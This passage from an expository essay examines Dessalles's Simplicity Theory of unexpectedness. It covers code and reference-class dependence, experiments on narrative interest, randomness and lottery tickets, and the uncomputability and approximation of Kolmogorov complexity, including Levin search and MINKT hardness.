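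One reason is that unexpectedness subtracts a length on one machine from a length on another. If a new language changes the description complexity C but the world model stays the same, U changes by the same amount. Suppose the idea "consecutive" took 22 bits instead of 10. The Powerball draw would then be no easier to describe than any other, and its unexpectedness would fall from 11.5 bits to zero. If the language of the world model changed as well, the two changes could cancel or add up. They would cancel completely only if they were equal, and the theorem gives only a maximum for each.

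The theorem also requires that the two machines can imitate each other, and real observers often can't. Dessalles counts only the descriptions that an observer actually finds. Someone who recognises the binary digits of π saves 9,500 bits on the first 10,000 digits and almost a million bits on the first million, while someone who doesn't recognise them saves nothing. The difference between their description lengths grows without limit, so no constant bounds it.

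The measure's dependence on the observer is partly an advantage for a theory of surprise. A geneticist and a lay person react differently to a crayfish with 200 chromosomes, so a measure that gave both the same value would be wrong. However, it is difficult to identify an observer's code without using the surprise that the code is supposed to explain.

### Codes without end markers

Dessalles's ranking of American presidents by web hits shows how much the choice of code can matter. It covers the ten most recent presidents as of 2011 and gives Barack Obama the empty string as his code word, George W. Bush "0", John Kennedy "1", Bill Clinton "00", Ronald Reagan "01" and so on. The ranking only roughly measures what people remember. Dessalles notes that George H. Bush came last partly because many pages about him omit his middle initial.

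The code has no end markers, and its Kraft sum is 3.375, where a prefix code can have at most 1. A standard way to mark the ends, described in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), is to put as many 1s as the word has bits, followed by a 0, in front of the word. A word of L bits then takes 2L + 1. Another option is to treat each president's share of the hits as a probability and take its negative logarithm:

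| President | Hits (millions) | Dessalles's code (bits) | With end markers (bits) | From share of hits (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 263 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| George W. Bush | 63.3 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Bill Clinton | 46.2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Richard Nixon | 14.2 | 2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| George H. Bush | 6.3 | 3 | 7 | 6.4 |

The missing markers cause a problem when lengths are added. The string "01" could mean Reagan, or George W. Bush followed by Kennedy. Even a receiver who knows that the string stands for two presidents can't tell whether they are Bush and Kennedy, Obama and Reagan, or Reagan and Obama.

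Suppose a shop sells medals of the ten presidents, each equally likely, in sealed packets. Producing a given medal takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Describing any president in Dessalles's code takes 3 bits or fewer, so every medal is unexpected, by 1.4 bits on average. Ten packets opened in a row would be unexpected by about 14 bits in total on average, more than the draw that caused the uproar in South Africa, although nothing remarkable had happened. If the code had end markers, only three of the ten medals would be unexpected.

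Dessalles (2008), in *Simplicity Theory*, replies that prefix codes are for communication, and that in his theory something outside the code marks where each word ends. That is reasonable for looking up a single item in memory. But the boundaries between words carry information, and the lottery formula log₂ N doesn't include any boundaries without counting their information. The code is safe for ranking single items by how easily they come to mind, but much less so for subtracting a sum of several lengths from Cw.

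Even with proper end markers, a joint description can be inefficient. *The Limits of Mathematics* constructs a universal machine in the programming language LISP and shows that a program for two objects needs at most 56 bits more than the separate programs combined. An overhead of 56 bits would cancel the 15 bits of surprise when two colleagues meet in Guatemala.

### Choosing the reference class

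The result also depends on the class of things to which the observer compares a situation. The death of a distant stranger came out at −22 bits because the observer had to pick her out from everyone alive. But suppose the observer makes harps, and knows that she was one of the world's 128 harp makers and the only one with the observer's surname. If "in my trade" and "has my surname" are among eight equally available ways of relating a person to oneself, each takes 3 bits:

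| How the observer picks her out | Bits for the class | Bits within the class | U, with Cw = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 7 billion people | 0 | 33 | −22 |
| One of 8 million people in one of 200 countries | 8 | 23 | −20 |
| One of 128 harp makers | 3 | 7 | +1 |
| The harp maker with the observer's surname | 6 | 0 | +5 |

The death is the same in every row, but the sign of U changes. In the theory, C is the length of the shortest description available, so the last row gives the correct value. However, if the observer had 64 such relations in mind instead of eight, each would take 6 bits to specify. The last two rows would then give −2 and −1, and the death would no longer be unexpected.

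The generation side also depends on a class. The figure of 11 bits comes from treating all the weeks of the woman's 40 years as equally likely. If the observer thought instead that one woman in 1,000 dies at that age each year, producing her death in a particular week would take 15.7 bits, and every value of U would rise by almost 5.

Dessalles (2008), in *Rare objects must be simple to be unexpected*, states the rule openly: choose the classes and features that make unexpectedness as large as possible. His example is the Inverted Jenny, an American stamp from 1918 on which the aeroplane is upside down. If there are N₀ stamps in all and P Inverted Jennies, then

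U ≥ log₂ N₀ − log₂ P − C(r) − C(f),

where r is the class of 1918 aeroplane stamps and f is the feature "inverted". A theorist could reduce P to 1 by choosing the feature "number k on the list of known Inverted Jennies", but C(f) would then grow by more than log₂ k. This pays off only when k is small, and only for specialists who know the list.

Counting the bits needed to specify classes and features guards against choosing classes to make an object seem unexpected, provided the code is fixed beforehand. By the same counting argument as for randomness deficiency, a prefix code can make at most one in 1,024 equally likely objects unexpected by 10 bits or more, whatever classes the theorist chooses. The limit is weaker for codes without end markers. For a ranked list of a million concepts, the Kraft sum is about 20, so up to 20 times as many objects could pass any given threshold. If a description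 joins two concepts from the list, the factor is 400.

The charge also doesn't cover every choice. The stamp calculation counts the bits needed to select which stamp the observer sees, although all the stamps already exist. Doing the same for the stranger changes the result from −22 to +11, as calculated earlier. Dessalles distinguishes between an object existing and being presented to the observer, but someone who hears of a death could reasonably use either calculation.

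### Can the theory fit any judgement?

Dessalles describes his explanation of what people find interesting as falsifiable, but a theorist who already knows what people find surprising could choose description lengths to match. For example, Dessalles counts a leaning tower as simpler than an upright one because it is an exception, like an irregular shape among squares. The reasoning is sound, but it allows a plain object to count as complex and an elaborate one as simple. When a rare feature doesn't surprise someone, the theorist can add that the concept was too complex for that person. The explanation is circular if the lack of surprise is the only evidence that the concept was too complex.

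Bayesian theories have the same problem. Sterkenburg presents a theorem showing that choosing a universal machine for Solomonoff's distribution is equivalent to choosing the initial weights of a very large set of hypotheses. Anyone who replaces description lengths with prior probabilities therefore still has to make an equivalent choice. Bayesians often reply that observers with different priors will agree once they have enough data. Neth points out that this holds for Solomonoff's priors, which nobody can compute, but not always for the computable approximations that a real observer could use. The reply also doesn't help with a single surprising event, which doesn't provide a long run of data. Unexpectedness is therefore no more arbitrary than its main rival, though this doesn't make either theory easier to test.

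We can make some predictions with less information about the code. If a change of language adds the same number of bits to every description, unexpectedness still falls by 1 bit each time an event's distance in time doubles and by 2 bits each time its distance in space doubles. The order of any two events by unexpectedness also stays the same.

The invariance theorem doesn't guarantee this prediction, because it allows the added length to vary from one description to another. Between an accident 100 metres away and one 10,000 kilometres away, the distance doubles 16.6 times, which makes a difference of 33 bits. A variation of 124 bits in the added length could hide that difference completely. The prediction therefore also assumes that people's codes give nearby places shorter addresses in a regular way. This assumption is plausible, and unlike the theorem, it is a claim about minds that psychologists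 can test.

The exact slopes also depend on the code. With the end markers used for the presidents, the fall would be 2 bits for each doubling of time and 4 for each doubling of distance. Both codes still predict a logarithmic decline in which doubling the distance has twice the effect of doubling the time.

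## What experiments with people show

Most experiments on unexpectedness have people pick the version of an event they find the most interesting, suspicious or surprising, rather than measuring slopes in bits. This makes it hard to tell the theories apart, because theories that predict different sizes for an effect often predict the same direction.

### Story endings

In *Understanding Narrative Interest*, Dimulescu and Dessalles (2009) gave 95 people, mostly engineers and students, 18 short stories in French. Each story had a gap and three possible ways to fill it, which the theory ranked by unexpectedness. Participants saw two of the three and clicked on the one that made the story more interesting.

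The least unexpected version came last in all 18 stories. The most unexpected version beat the middle one by a statistically significant margin in 13. The paper also combines the votes into an overall ranking and reports that the most unexpected version ranked first in 17 stories, but the ranking in its table puts the middle version ahead of it in three.

For three stories, Dimulescu and Dessalles also calculated the unexpectedness of each version:

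| Story | Versions, most unexpected first | Unexpectedness (bits) | Votes, first v. second | Votes, second v. third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phone company makes an offer just after the narrator has bought a phone | 10 minutes, 1 hour or 2 weeks later | 13, 10.5, 2 | 29–4 | 28–6 |
| Number of inhabitants of a town | 4444, 4000, 3856 | 10, 6.6, 0 | 35–1 | 21–11 |
| Number plate of a new car | 999 NNN, 253 NNN, 253 UPV | 16, 9.4, 0 | 28–5 | 22–11 |

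The theory predicts the right order in all three, but not the right amounts. The second and third versions always differ by more bits than the first and second do, yet the vote between them was always closer. Interest might rise faster than the number of bits, or people might read 4,000 as a rounded number, but the theory includes neither effect.

One exception is a story in which police find two drowned women with matching tattoos. Participants chose between two tattoos that were both red and two red tattoos of the same Japanese dragon. The dragon makes the coincidence much stronger, but participants preferred it by only 17 votes to 14. One participant commented on choosing "something less interesting but more credible". The more unexpected an invented story is, the more reason readers have to doubt that it happened. There was also a prize for the participants who agreed most often with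 the majority, which gave everyone a reason to guess what others would choose.

Dessalles used a similar method in the study of luck mentioned earlier, but asked participants to choose the version of each story that produced the strongest emotion. In one story, a faulty machine injures a worker, and 75% of participants chose the version in which the repair was due the next day rather than ten days or six weeks later. In another, a girl on her way to visit a friend might have been in an accident, and 71% chose the version in which she was one of two guests rather than one of four or one of the whole class. According to the theory, this is because picking out one of two guests takes fewer bits, but one of two guests is also likely to be a closer friend.

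Simplicity Theory's website at Telecom Paris says that experiments clearly confirm the theory's predictions, but it goes too far in adding that no alternative theory seems able to make them. Ten kilos of heroin is a rarer find than five, quadruplets are rarer than triplets, and an offer within ten minutes is less likely than one within an hour. Dimulescu and Dessalles accept that probability gives approximately the right answers for unusual amounts and for closeness in time or space. A likelihood ratio between a regular cause and chance can handle the town with 4,444 inhabitants. Simplicity Theory covers all of these cases with one formula, which is a point in its favour, but the votes alone don't favour it over a combination of probability and likelihood ratios.

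### Complex and simple improbabilities

People call a far-fetched explanation improbable because it is complicated, but they also call the lottery draw 1-2-3-4-5-6 improbable, because it is simple. Saillenfest and Dessalles suggest that people use generation complexity alone when they judge an event in advance, and unexpectedness when they judge it afterwards. They think the word "probable" can prompt either judgement.

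Simplicity Theory offers an explanation of the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a combination of two things as more probable than one of them alone. Suppose Paul used to be a Green activist. People tend to find it more probable that he drives a big SUV that runs on liquefied gas than that he drives a big SUV, even though the second case includes the first. In Simplicity Theory, the cleaner fuel lowers the generation complexity because it makes it easier to explain why an activist would own such a car. Adding that the car is red doesn't help explain why he owns it. With 16 possible colours, this detail adds 4 bits to both generation complexity and description complexity, so unexpectedness stays the same. People who judge by generation complexity should then correctly rate a red SUV as less probable than an SUV. The account is neat, but a theorist who can choose between generation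 complexity and unexpectedness after seeing people's answers has a lot of freedom to fit them.

Saillenfest and Dessalles then looked for a case that probability couldn't explain. In their story, a writer accuses a man of publishing her manuscript as his own, and proves it by showing that she hid her name in the text. They informally asked students which details would help her most. All the students chose the longer name, Schildget over Sami, and the simpler rule for finding it, which was to take the first letter of every chapter. The other rule took the first or second letter, depending on whether the chapter number was odd or even. In the theory, the strength of the evidence is the complexity of the name minus the complexity of the rule.

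A probabilistic model can explain why the rule matters using only the usual correction for trying many tests, though Saillenfest and Dessalles argue that it would need many ad hoc assumptions. If all letters are equally likely, a given rule produces a particular nine-letter name by chance with a probability of about 2⁻⁴². A rule that takes k bits to describe is one of about 2ᵏ that the writer could have tried, so the probability that at least one of them works is at most about 2ᵏ⁻⁴², which is the same as the theory's 2⁻ᵁ.

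Their main experiment had 352 online participants, although the reported gender counts add up to 382. This time a writer accused a man of copying a passage, and participants made six choices, each between two details. The choices supported the theory when the details concerned the length of the passage, the length of the two books, or whether the passage appeared in one piece or in three. A probabilistic model can also explain these results.

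The most distinctive result was that participants found plagiarism more likely when the passage was on page 5 of the man's book than when it was on page 122. A model in which every page is equally likely predicts no difference, but page 5 takes about 4.6 fewer bits to describe than page 122. Whether the passage was on page 3 or page 43 of the writer's own book had no significant effect. Saillenfest and Dessalles suggest that some participants thought a plagiarist would avoid copying from the conspicuous opening pages. If so, those participants should also have expected a plagiarist to avoid putting the copied passage on page 5.

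### Judgements of randomness

Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested their likelihood ratio on data from a 1937 radio experiment. Psychics tried to transmit a random sequence of five symbols, such as heads and tails, and 20,099 listeners sent in the sequences they thought they had received. Their answers were unrelated to what the psychics had sent, but some sequences were much more popular than others.

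In the model, a listener chooses each symbol so that the most recent part of the sequence looks as random as possible. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum left out the sequence that alternates throughout, the model's ranking of the sequences by popularity had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking. The model wrongly predicted that the alternating sequence would be popular because it didn't count alternation as a pattern. With one fitted parameter, the model switches symbols 60% of the time when both choices are otherwise equally good, which is about how often people switch when they try to produce random sequences.

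Griffiths and Tenenbaum also used data from 1,770 people who had picked a number from 0 to 9, most often 7. Their list of regularities contained the multiples of 2, 3 and 5, the powers of 2, and the numbers at or next to the ends of the range. The number 7 is in none of these groups, and the model's ranking of all ten numbers had a correlation of 0.99 with people's choices. The psychologists who collected the data had already explained the popularity of 7 by its lack of such properties, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Neither dataset measures surprise. The birthday study described earlier comes closer, since 93 Stanford students judged coincidences in 14 kinds of relationship between dates.

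Description length can also explain the preference for alternation. Griffiths and colleagues describe work by Falk and Konold (1997), who found that people consider a sequence more random if they find it harder to memorise. Falk and Konold scored sequences with a simple code that counts one point for each run of the same symbol and two for each alternating stretch. HHTTHTHTH scores 4 because it has two runs and one alternating stretch. Sequences that switch symbols about 60% of the time have the highest average score, and people also judge them the most random.

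For at least one class of stimuli, difficulty of encoding doesn't predict what people call random. In a separate paper from their 2003 work on algorithmic complexity, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003) found that the regularities people detect in a binary sequence also depend on how it is presented. The same sequence can therefore have several description lengths even for one person.

### Finding the real lottery ticket

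In 2009 the Bulgarian lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row, and a commission investigated. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* uses this case to argue that people respond to randomness deficiency, and tests the idea on 130 students at Maynooth University in Ireland.

Each student saw two sets of five number sequences. One sequence in each set came from a real, randomly generated ticket for the Irish lottery, which draws six numbers from 45. A computer chose the other four to be more compressible. The students ranked the five by how likely each was to be the real ticket.

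To measure compressibility, the researchers wrote a code that gives short code words to small gaps between successive numbers. It uses 12 bits for 1-2-3-4-5-6 and an average of 30.9 bits for the winning numbers from six years of draws. The real tickets took 31 and 30 bits, while the others took between 15 and 29. The students ranked the real ticket first 64% of the time in one set and 66% in the other, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Sequences ranked first averaged about 28 bits, and those ranked last about 19.

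The students were clearly good at recognising a typical lottery ticket, but it's less certain that they used randomness deficiency to do it. Listing a ticket's position among all 8.1 million possible tickets takes 23 bits. A sequence that needs more than this in the gap code isn't compressible, so its deficiency should be zero. Three of the five sequences in each set needed at least 23 bits. Students who used only this measure could have ruled out the other two and guessed among the remaining three, succeeding 33% of the time. The students did about twice as well. Either they noticed patterns that the gap code missed, or they compared each sequence with their idea of a typical ticket.

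The researchers also asked participants about the origin of the numbers and avoided the word "surprise". A likelihood ratio between chance and deliberate selection would rank the sequences in much the same order. The researchers accept that their approach is equivalent to the Bayesian one in the limit, but think it is better suited to the first moment of surprise.

### Contrast with what was expected

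Probability predicts surprise well in some settings. Reisenzein (2000) asked people multiple-choice questions and recorded how confident they were in their answers. When they learned the correct answers, their surprise was closely related to their earlier confidence.

Teigen and Keren (2003) found cases in which the more probable event was the more surprising one. In one story, Erik is running a 5,000-metre race. Participants thought he was more likely to win when he was second behind one clear leader than when all the runners were in a large group. But they said his victory would surprise them more when there was a clear leader. Teigen and Keren concluded that surprise depends on the contrast between what happened and what people expected to happen.

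This counts against surprisal, but not against every measure based on probability. Suppose Erik has a 10% chance of winning in a group of ten equally matched competitors, and a 20% chance behind a leader who has the other 80%. His victory has a surprisal of 3.3 bits in the first race and 2.3 in the second, which is the wrong order. Subtracting the surprisal of the most probable outcome corrects the order, giving 0 bits for the first race and 2 for the second. This difference is the Residual Information Surprise discussed earlier, which failed as a reward for learning agents.

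Simplicity Theory can also give the right order if the observer has to pick the winner out of the group, because the description then takes as many bits as the victory took to produce. But if the observer already has Erik in mind, the description is short in both cases, and the theory gives the same wrong order as surprisal.

### Difficulty of explanation

Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others* (2015), propose that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. They ran eight experiments with students at University College Dublin, who read short stories with surprising outcomes. In one story, a swimmer's skin turns red, which is easy to explain, or turquoise, which isn't. The main results for surprise were:

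| Students analysed | Comparison | Mean surprise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Stories with familiar or unfamiliar kinds of outcome | 3.74 v. 5.19 |
| 40 | With or without a partial explanation | 2.90 v. 4.41 |
| 39 | After explaining the outcome or answering other questions | 4.40 v. 5.27 |
| 56 | The same comparison, with other students | 5.09 v. 5.56 |
| 40 | After giving one or three explanations of a familiar outcome | 3.17 v. 3.75 |
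| 32 | With a helpful or misleading keyword | 4.52 v. 5.37 |

In the keyword experiment, a man on holiday in a French village looks up from his café table and sees either his neighbour from home or a charging rhino, depending on the version. Only the word "copycat" suggests an explanation for the neighbour, and only "circus" suggests one for the rhino.

Foster and Keane then asked another 32 students to estimate the probability of each outcome. The keywords had no significant effect on these estimates, and the estimates predicted surprise in only one of four conditions. Foster and Keane conclude that probability is a poor predictor of surprise.

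That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The largest difference in surprise was between familiar and unfamiliar outcomes, and their estimated probabilities also differed greatly, at 37% and 10%. The keywords also moved the average estimates, calculated from the published group results, in the expected direction. Estimates for familiar outcomes fell from 40% with a helpful word to 34% with a misleading one, and estimates for unfamiliar outcomes fell from 11% to 8%. Each student judged only two stories in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

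Foster and Keane also cite an earlier study of the stories in their first experiment. In that study, people's estimates of the outcome's probability correlated with surprise at −0.52, but the contrast between expected and actual outcomes didn't predict surprise. Foster and Keane discount the correlation because people estimated the probability after learning the outcome. The finding about contrast suggests that Teigen and Keren's contrast effect doesn't hold for every kind of story.

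Most of Foster and Keane's results also fit Simplicity Theory. A hint that explains part of how an event came about lowers the event's generation complexity, so it should make the event less unexpected.

Students asked for three explanations of an event were more surprised by it than students asked for one, which is much harder to explain with the other theories. Thinking of more causes can't lengthen the simplest one, and if anything it should make the event seem more probable. This result is the best evidence that a feeling of effort contributes to surprise, but the difference was 0.58 points between two groups of 20 students, and it appeared only for familiar outcomes. Asking for three explanations may also have suggested to the students that the event was puzzling.

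Effort alone doesn't explain the reaction to the Powerball draw, because "it was chance" explains 5-6-7-8-9-10 as easily as any other result. The theory also needs to explain why patterns call for an explanation before it can say that people find chance less satisfying for a consecutive draw. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* offers an explanation by treating randomness deficiency as the quick estimate of how much work an explanation will take.

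### Memory for sequences

Experiments on memory provide better evidence that people use short descriptions, because researchers compare people's errors with a code they have written down. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) proposed a small mental language that describes sequences by repetition, alternation and loops within loops. For example, AABBAABBAABBAABB has the short description "two As, two Bs, four times". The complexity of a sequence is the length of its shortest description in this language.

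In five experiments, participants heard or saw a repeated sequence and tried to detect occasional wrong items. They missed more wrong items in sequences with longer descriptions and rated these sequences as more complex. The probability of one item following another explained part of the results, but description length explained more. It also did better than six earlier models of how people encode sequences.

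Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity while people listened to sequences of 16 sounds (*Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*). Activity increased with description length when the sequence was correct. The response to a wrong sound was weaker in sequences with longer descriptions.

A listener with perfect memory would predict every sound in a familiar sequence, so a wrong sound would be equally surprising in any such sequence. Real listeners' responses to wrong sounds suggest that they make weaker predictions when they can't compress the sequence well. This supports the idea that people predict using short descriptions, but it doesn't show that surprise is the difference between two complexities, because surprisal would produce the same result if the listener's probabilities came from the compressed description.

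### How to tell the theories apart

A better test would change the situation in ways that move the theories in different directions. Suppose people watch a lottery machine draw six numbers from 49, and the result is 1-2-3-4-5-6. In one condition, they know beforehand that the mixer sticks in one draw out of 1,000 and then releases the first six balls in order. In another, they have to think of three explanations before they rate their surprise:

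| Change | Surprisal | Likelihood ratio | Unexpectedness | Effort of explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive draw instead of an ordinary one | Same | Rises | Rises | Unclear |
| Known fault in the mixer | Falls | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Three explanations instead of one | Same | Same | Same | Rises |

Once the fault is known, two theories that gave the same value for the Powerball draw give different values. The fault reduces the generation complexity from 23.7 bits to 10. If the description still takes 8.5 bits, as in the earlier table, unexpectedness falls from about 15 bits to 1.5. But if the fault is now the only regular cause that people consider, the likelihood ratio rises from about 15 bits to 24, because the fault would produce exactly this draw. Bayesian surprise would also rise, since the draw would convince almost everyone that the mixer had stuck.

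Real draws would avoid the credibility problem of the invented stories. They would need a smaller lottery, because six consecutive numbers from 49 hardly ever come up. With three numbers from ten, about one fair draw in 15 is consecutive, so the researchers wouldn't have to rig the draw.

Researchers could combine ratings with physical measures. *The cognitive-evolutionary model of surprise*, a review of the evidence, reports that people's pupils regularly widen and their hearts regularly slow when a repeated stimulus suddenly changes, though researchers disagree about whether these reactions are specific to surprise. The expected facial expression is rare.

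The researchers would also need to measure description length separately. They could give other participants a memory test like Planton and colleagues', use the errors to estimate how many bits each draw takes to describe, and publish the estimates before collecting any surprise ratings. They could then test whether surprise increases with the number of bits. The votes on the phone offer, the town and the number plate leave that in doubt.

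## Why shortest descriptions cannot be computed and are hard to approximate

A memory test can estimate how many bits people use for a lottery draw, but it can't show whether a shorter description exists. No general method can determine this for long strings. A limit on running time makes shortest descriptions computable in principle, but the search quickly becomes too long for any real observer.

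### A proof from the Berry paradox

The proof that K is uncomputable resembles a puzzle that Bertrand Russell credited to the librarian G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest positive whole number that no phrase of fewer than twenty words can describe" has only fifteen words, so it seems to describe a number that no phrase that short can describe. The puzzle depends on the vagueness of "describe". Replacing phrases with programs removes that vagueness and turns the puzzle into a proof.

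Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute K(x) for every string x. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits. The extra instructions, including the number one million, might take another 1,000 bits. This would be an 11,000-bit program for a string whose shortest program has at least a million bits, which is impossible. A longer program for K leads to the same contradiction if we replace one million with a large enough number n, because stating n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits, so the whole program is still shorter than n bits.

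We can't compute K(x) by running every program shorter than x and keeping the shortest one that prints x, because some programs run forever and no procedure can always tell which (the halting problem). Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, cites a result by Kummer that anyone who could recognise the incompressible strings could also work out which programs halt. On some universal machines, this takes only polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Milovanov constructs another machine on which polynomial time isn't enough, even for someone who can look up whether any string's complexity is below any given number.

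### Upper bounds without lower bounds

An observer can still approach K(x) from above. Its first estimate is the length of a program that contains a copy of x. It then runs the first program for one step, the first two for two steps each, the first three for three, and so on, so that programs that never halt don't block the others. Whenever a shorter program prints x and halts, the observer lowers its estimate to that program's length. For 10,000 binary digits of π, the estimate would fall from slightly over 10,000 bits to 500 or less.

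The estimate eventually reaches K(x), but the observer never learns that it has, because a shorter program may still be running. No formula can give a safe time to stop waiting, because such a formula would make K computable.

Let N be the number of strings with a complexity of at most m bits. Fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ programs are that short, so N takes at most m + 1 bits to write down. An observer who knew m and N could list all of these strings by running every program of up to m bits in parallel until N different strings had appeared. Every string missing from the list would have a complexity above m. A program that computes N from m could therefore be extended slightly to print the first missing string. Since that string has a complexity above m, the original program must be nearly m bits long.

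Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that mathematical proof has the same limit. Suppose a 20,000-bit program can check proofs in a system of axioms and rules that proves only true statements. With 1,000 more bits of instructions, it could go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one showing that some string has a complexity above a million bits, and print that string. A 21,000-bit program would then print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. So the system contains no such proof, and the same argument rules out a proof of any lower bound much above 21,000 bits.

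Yet nearly all long strings are complex. By the counting argument, fewer than one in a million strings of a million bits can be compressed by more than 20 bits. The others have complexities of at least 999,980 bits, but the system can't prove this for any of them. Adding an axiom that a particular string is incompressible would make the system about a million bits longer, because the axiom would have to contain the string.

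An observer that knows where a string came from can be confident, without a proof, that the string has no short description. For example, a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have none. But this confidence depends on assuming that chance produced the string, and a surprised observer has begun to doubt that assumption.

Chaitin's limit matters less for short objects. A Powerball draw takes about 25 bits to describe, far fewer than any useful proof system does. Only about 34 million programs are shorter than 25 bits, and mathematicians could try to prove whether each one halts. For lottery draws, the choice of machine is the bigger obstacle.

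### The error in unexpectedness

Unexpectedness depends on two shortest lengths, Cw and C, and the observer may miss either one. Suppose the best causal story it has found is w bits too long and the best description is e bits too long. Neither error can be negative, because nothing is shorter than the shortest. The estimate of U is then

(Cw + w) − (C + e) = U + w − e.

The estimate of U is too high if w is larger than e, and too low if e is larger. A player who doesn't notice that 5-6-7-8-9-10 is consecutive overestimates C by 11.5 bits, and so finds the draw completely unsurprising. In the earlier rash example, a doctor who thinks of the rare disease but forgets the allergy puts Cw at 7 bits instead of 5.4. The estimate of U rises from 0.4 to 2 bits, so the rash seems more surprising than it should.

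The two errors can also cancel, in which case a better description makes the estimate of U worse. Suppose someone has used a 500-bit program to display 10,000 binary digits of π on a screen. The observer's world model allows for such programs, so the true values of Cw and C are both about 500 bits:

| What the observer has worked out | Estimate of Cw (bits) | Estimate of C (bits) | Estimate of U (bits) |
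|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| The digits are those of π | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| A program for π could have displayed them | 500 | 500 | 0 |

As the search continues, the estimates of Cw and C can only fall, but their difference, the estimate of U, can rise and fall many times. An observer who stops searching therefore doesn't know how large the remaining error is, or even whether the estimate of U is too high or too low.

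When the observer knows Cw exactly, the error in the estimate of U has a fixed sign. In a fair lottery, Cw is the logarithm of the number of possible draws, so w is zero and the estimate can only be too low. The 11.5 bits for the Powerball draw are therefore a lower bound, given the code used earlier, and a hidden pattern could only make the draw more unexpected. The same holds for randomness deficiency, where the size of the set is known. Schmidhuber's reward avoids the problem because it compares two lengths that the agent's compressor has reached and doesn't use the shortest possible one.

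### Searching within a time limit

A time limit removes the uncomputability. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, which is the quantity that Herrmann and Schmidhuber plotted as a curve. To compute it, an observer can run every program for t steps and then stop it, so programs that run forever cause no difficulty. The number of programs does, because it doubles with each extra bit. The times below are for a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second and gives each program a million steps:

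| Longest programs tried | Number of programs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 bits | 67 million | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 50 bits | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 38 minutes |
| 75 bits | 7.6 × 10²² | 2,400 years |
| 100 bits | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 80 billion years |

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that doesn't require a fixed time limit. Levin complexity, written Kt(x), adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

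Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : program p prints x in t steps }.

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit, as in the version of Schmidhuber's theory that Looks discussed. If the 500-bit program for π takes about a million steps, the digits have a Levin complexity of at most 520 bits. A program that copies out the digits takes only around 10,000 steps, but its total is about 10,014 bits.

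Levin also described a search that gives shorter programs more time. In round k, it runs every program of length l, for each l up to k, for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps. If the programs form a prefix code, the Kraft inequality limits the whole round to 2ᵏ steps. A program of length l that needs t steps finishes in round l + ⌈log₂ t⌉, so x first appears in round Kt(x). By then, the search has taken fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps, where k = Kt(x).

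Levin search finds a 20-bit program that runs for a million steps in round 40. At a billion steps a second, the whole search takes at most 37 minutes. For a 40-bit program with the same running time, the limit is 73 years. Levin search is slower than the best program by a factor of at most about 4 × 2ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but for the 500-bit program for π it is 2⁵⁰², so the guarantee is useful only when the program is very short.

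### Recognising that a short program exists

Exhaustive search is slow, but a faster method might exist. Complexity theorists study this possibility through MINKT, the problem of deciding whether some program of at most s bits prints a string x within t steps. The input writes t as a row of t ones, so a method that takes about t steps counts as fast.

MINKT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Anyone who claims that x has a short program can present the program, and a checker only has to run it for t steps. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Ker-I Ko asked in 1991 whether MINKT is NP-complete. In their October 2026 survey, Goldberg and colleagues report that nobody has proved that it is. They also point out that an agent usually needs more than an answer to MINKT.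 A fast way to recognise that a short program exists doesn't automatically give a fast way to find it.

Researchers have made more progress with partial strings, in which some symbols are left open. In the string 01∗1∗∗, for example, each asterisk can stand for either bit, and the task is to find the shortest program that outputs a string fitting the pattern. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that this version of MINKT is NP-hard. The proof uses a fast randomized method to turn any problem in NP into a question about partial strings. It also shows that it is NP-hard to approximate the answer within a small factor that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input's length.

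This version is closer to an agent's situation than the original. An agent sees only part of its surroundings and looks for a short description that fits that part, regardless of what the rest is like. Hirahara proves a similar result for learning from labelled examples. Finding some rule that fits all the examples is easy here, but deciding whether a short program can express such a rule is NP-hard. This holds even when the only alternative is that every program up to a considerably greater length does hardly better than guessing. A learner can therefore have a rule that fits every example and still be unable to tell whether it has found any structure.

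Hirahara also explains why complete strings are harder to handle. A translation without random choices would have to turn every unsolvable problem into a particular string that has no short, fast program, and few techniques can prove this about a particular string. This difficulty is related to Chaitin's limit. Random choices easily produce complex strings, but there is evidence that they wouldn't be enough with the usual methods of proof.

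The same difficulties affect the minimum circuit size problem (MCSP), which asks for the smallest circuit that computes a given table of outputs. A circuit is another kind of description, and a small circuit for a million-entry table compresses it as a short program would. Hirahara recounts that Levin delayed publishing his original work on NP-completeness because he hoped to include MCSP. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) describes the NP-hardness of MCSP as open since at least the 1970s.

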